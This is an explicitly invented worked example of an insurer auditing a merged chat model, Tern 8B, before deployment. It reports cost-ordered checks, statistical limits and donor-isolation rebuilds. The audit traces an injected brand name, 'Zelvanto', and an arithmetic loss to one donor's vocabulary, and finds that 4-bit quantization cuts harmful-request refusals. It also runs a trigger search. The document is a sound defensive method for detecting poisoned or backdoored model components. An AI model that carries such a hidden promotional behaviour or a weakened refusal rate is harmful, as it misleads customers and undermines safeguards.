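Every name, result and price in this example is invented. An insurer wants to use Tern 8B, a chat model, to answer about 20,000 customer questions a day in English and Portuguese. Tern was built from a base model, Plover, and two donors, Clerk and Lingua. Plover has eight billion weights, and Clerk is a version of it fine-tuned on insurance letters. Lingua comes from a different model family and supplied Tern's vocabulary, including 40,000 tokens that Plover lacked. The insurer plans to serve Tern in a 4-bit format.

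Before testing, the insurer sets its limits. Compared with Plover, the model may lose at most three points on knowledge, four on arithmetic and four on refusals of harmful requests, and the whole 95% range for each loss must stay within its limit. The model must also refuse at least 85% of harmful requests. Any unexplained token that rises significantly blocks the release.

The cheapest checks come first:

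| Step | GPU hours | Working hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Files, tokenizer and chat template | 0 | 3 | Nothing suspicious, but there is no second copy of Lingua to compare with |
| 2. Clean rebuild | 1 | 1 | Matches to within one rounding step |
| 3. Vocabulary scan | 1 | 2 | 212 of the 40,000 new tokens fail the repetition prompts |
| 4. Emission rates on 3,000 prompts | 1 | 2 | "Zelvanto", an unknown brand name, appears in 41 answers |
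| 5. Ability tests | 4 | 1 | Knowledge passes, arithmetic fails |
| 6. Refusals of 800 harmful requests | 2 | 5 | Passes |
| 7. Rebuilds with one donor each | 2 | 1 | Both faults come with Lingua |
| 8. Repaired model in 4-bit format | 5 | 2 | Refusals fail |
| 9. Repaired model in 8-bit format | 5 | 2 | All limits met |
| 10. Trigger search | 8 | 3 | No phrase found that drastically changes answers |

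On the knowledge test, 150 of 3,000 answers change from right to wrong and 126 from wrong to right, a net change of −0.8 points (range −1.9 to +0.3). On the arithmetic test, 118 of 1,319 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, a net change of −5.9 points (range −7.8 to −4.1). Even the smallest drop in the arithmetic range exceeds the limit.

The brand name turns up in answers about recipes and tax forms. Plover never writes it, and Lingua does so once in 3,000 answers. The clean rebuild produces it about as often as the uploaded model, which means that whoever merged Tern followed the stated recipe and the fault was already in the parts. Two further builds show which part:

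| Build | Answers with "Zelvanto" | Arithmetic | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plover | 0 of 3,000 | 74.0% | 92% |
| Plover and Clerk | 0 of 3,000 | 73.5% | 91% |
| Plover with Lingua's vocabulary | 44 of 3,000 | 68.6% | 92% |
| Plover with both | 41 of 3,000 | 68.1% | 91% |

Lingua's vocabulary alone produces both faults at almost full strength, so neither fault requires both donors. The arithmetic loss is probably an unintended result of Lingua splitting numbers differently from Plover, but the brand name does not look accidental.

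The insurer discards Lingua and merges Clerk into Plover with Plover's own vocabulary, so Portuguese answers now take more tokens and cost more to generate. It considered keeping Lingua and blocking the one token, but Lingua may contain others like it. A token that never appeared in 3,000 answers could still be emitted in up to about 0.13% of them, or to about 26 customers a day. Blocking the token also would not repair the arithmetic.

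The insurer tests 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the repaired model on the kind of server that will handle customers' questions, using prompts it held back from the first round. In the planned 4-bit format, the model refuses only 79% of harmful requests, 13 points fewer than Plover, although its knowledge score has barely changed. The 8-bit version refuses 90.5%, which is 1.5 points fewer than Plover. The range for that drop is 0.1 to 2.9 points, so it is probably real but within the limit. The 8-bit version's arithmetic score is 73.3%, also within its limit.

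The insurer runs the trigger search last, on Clerk and the repaired model, because it takes the most computing time and an earlier search would have included a model the insurer was about to reject. The whole audit takes 22 hours of work and 29 GPU hours, which cost about $90 at $3 an hour. The insurer releases the 8-bit version and reports Lingua to the hub as suspicious, without claiming that its maker planted the brand name on purpose.
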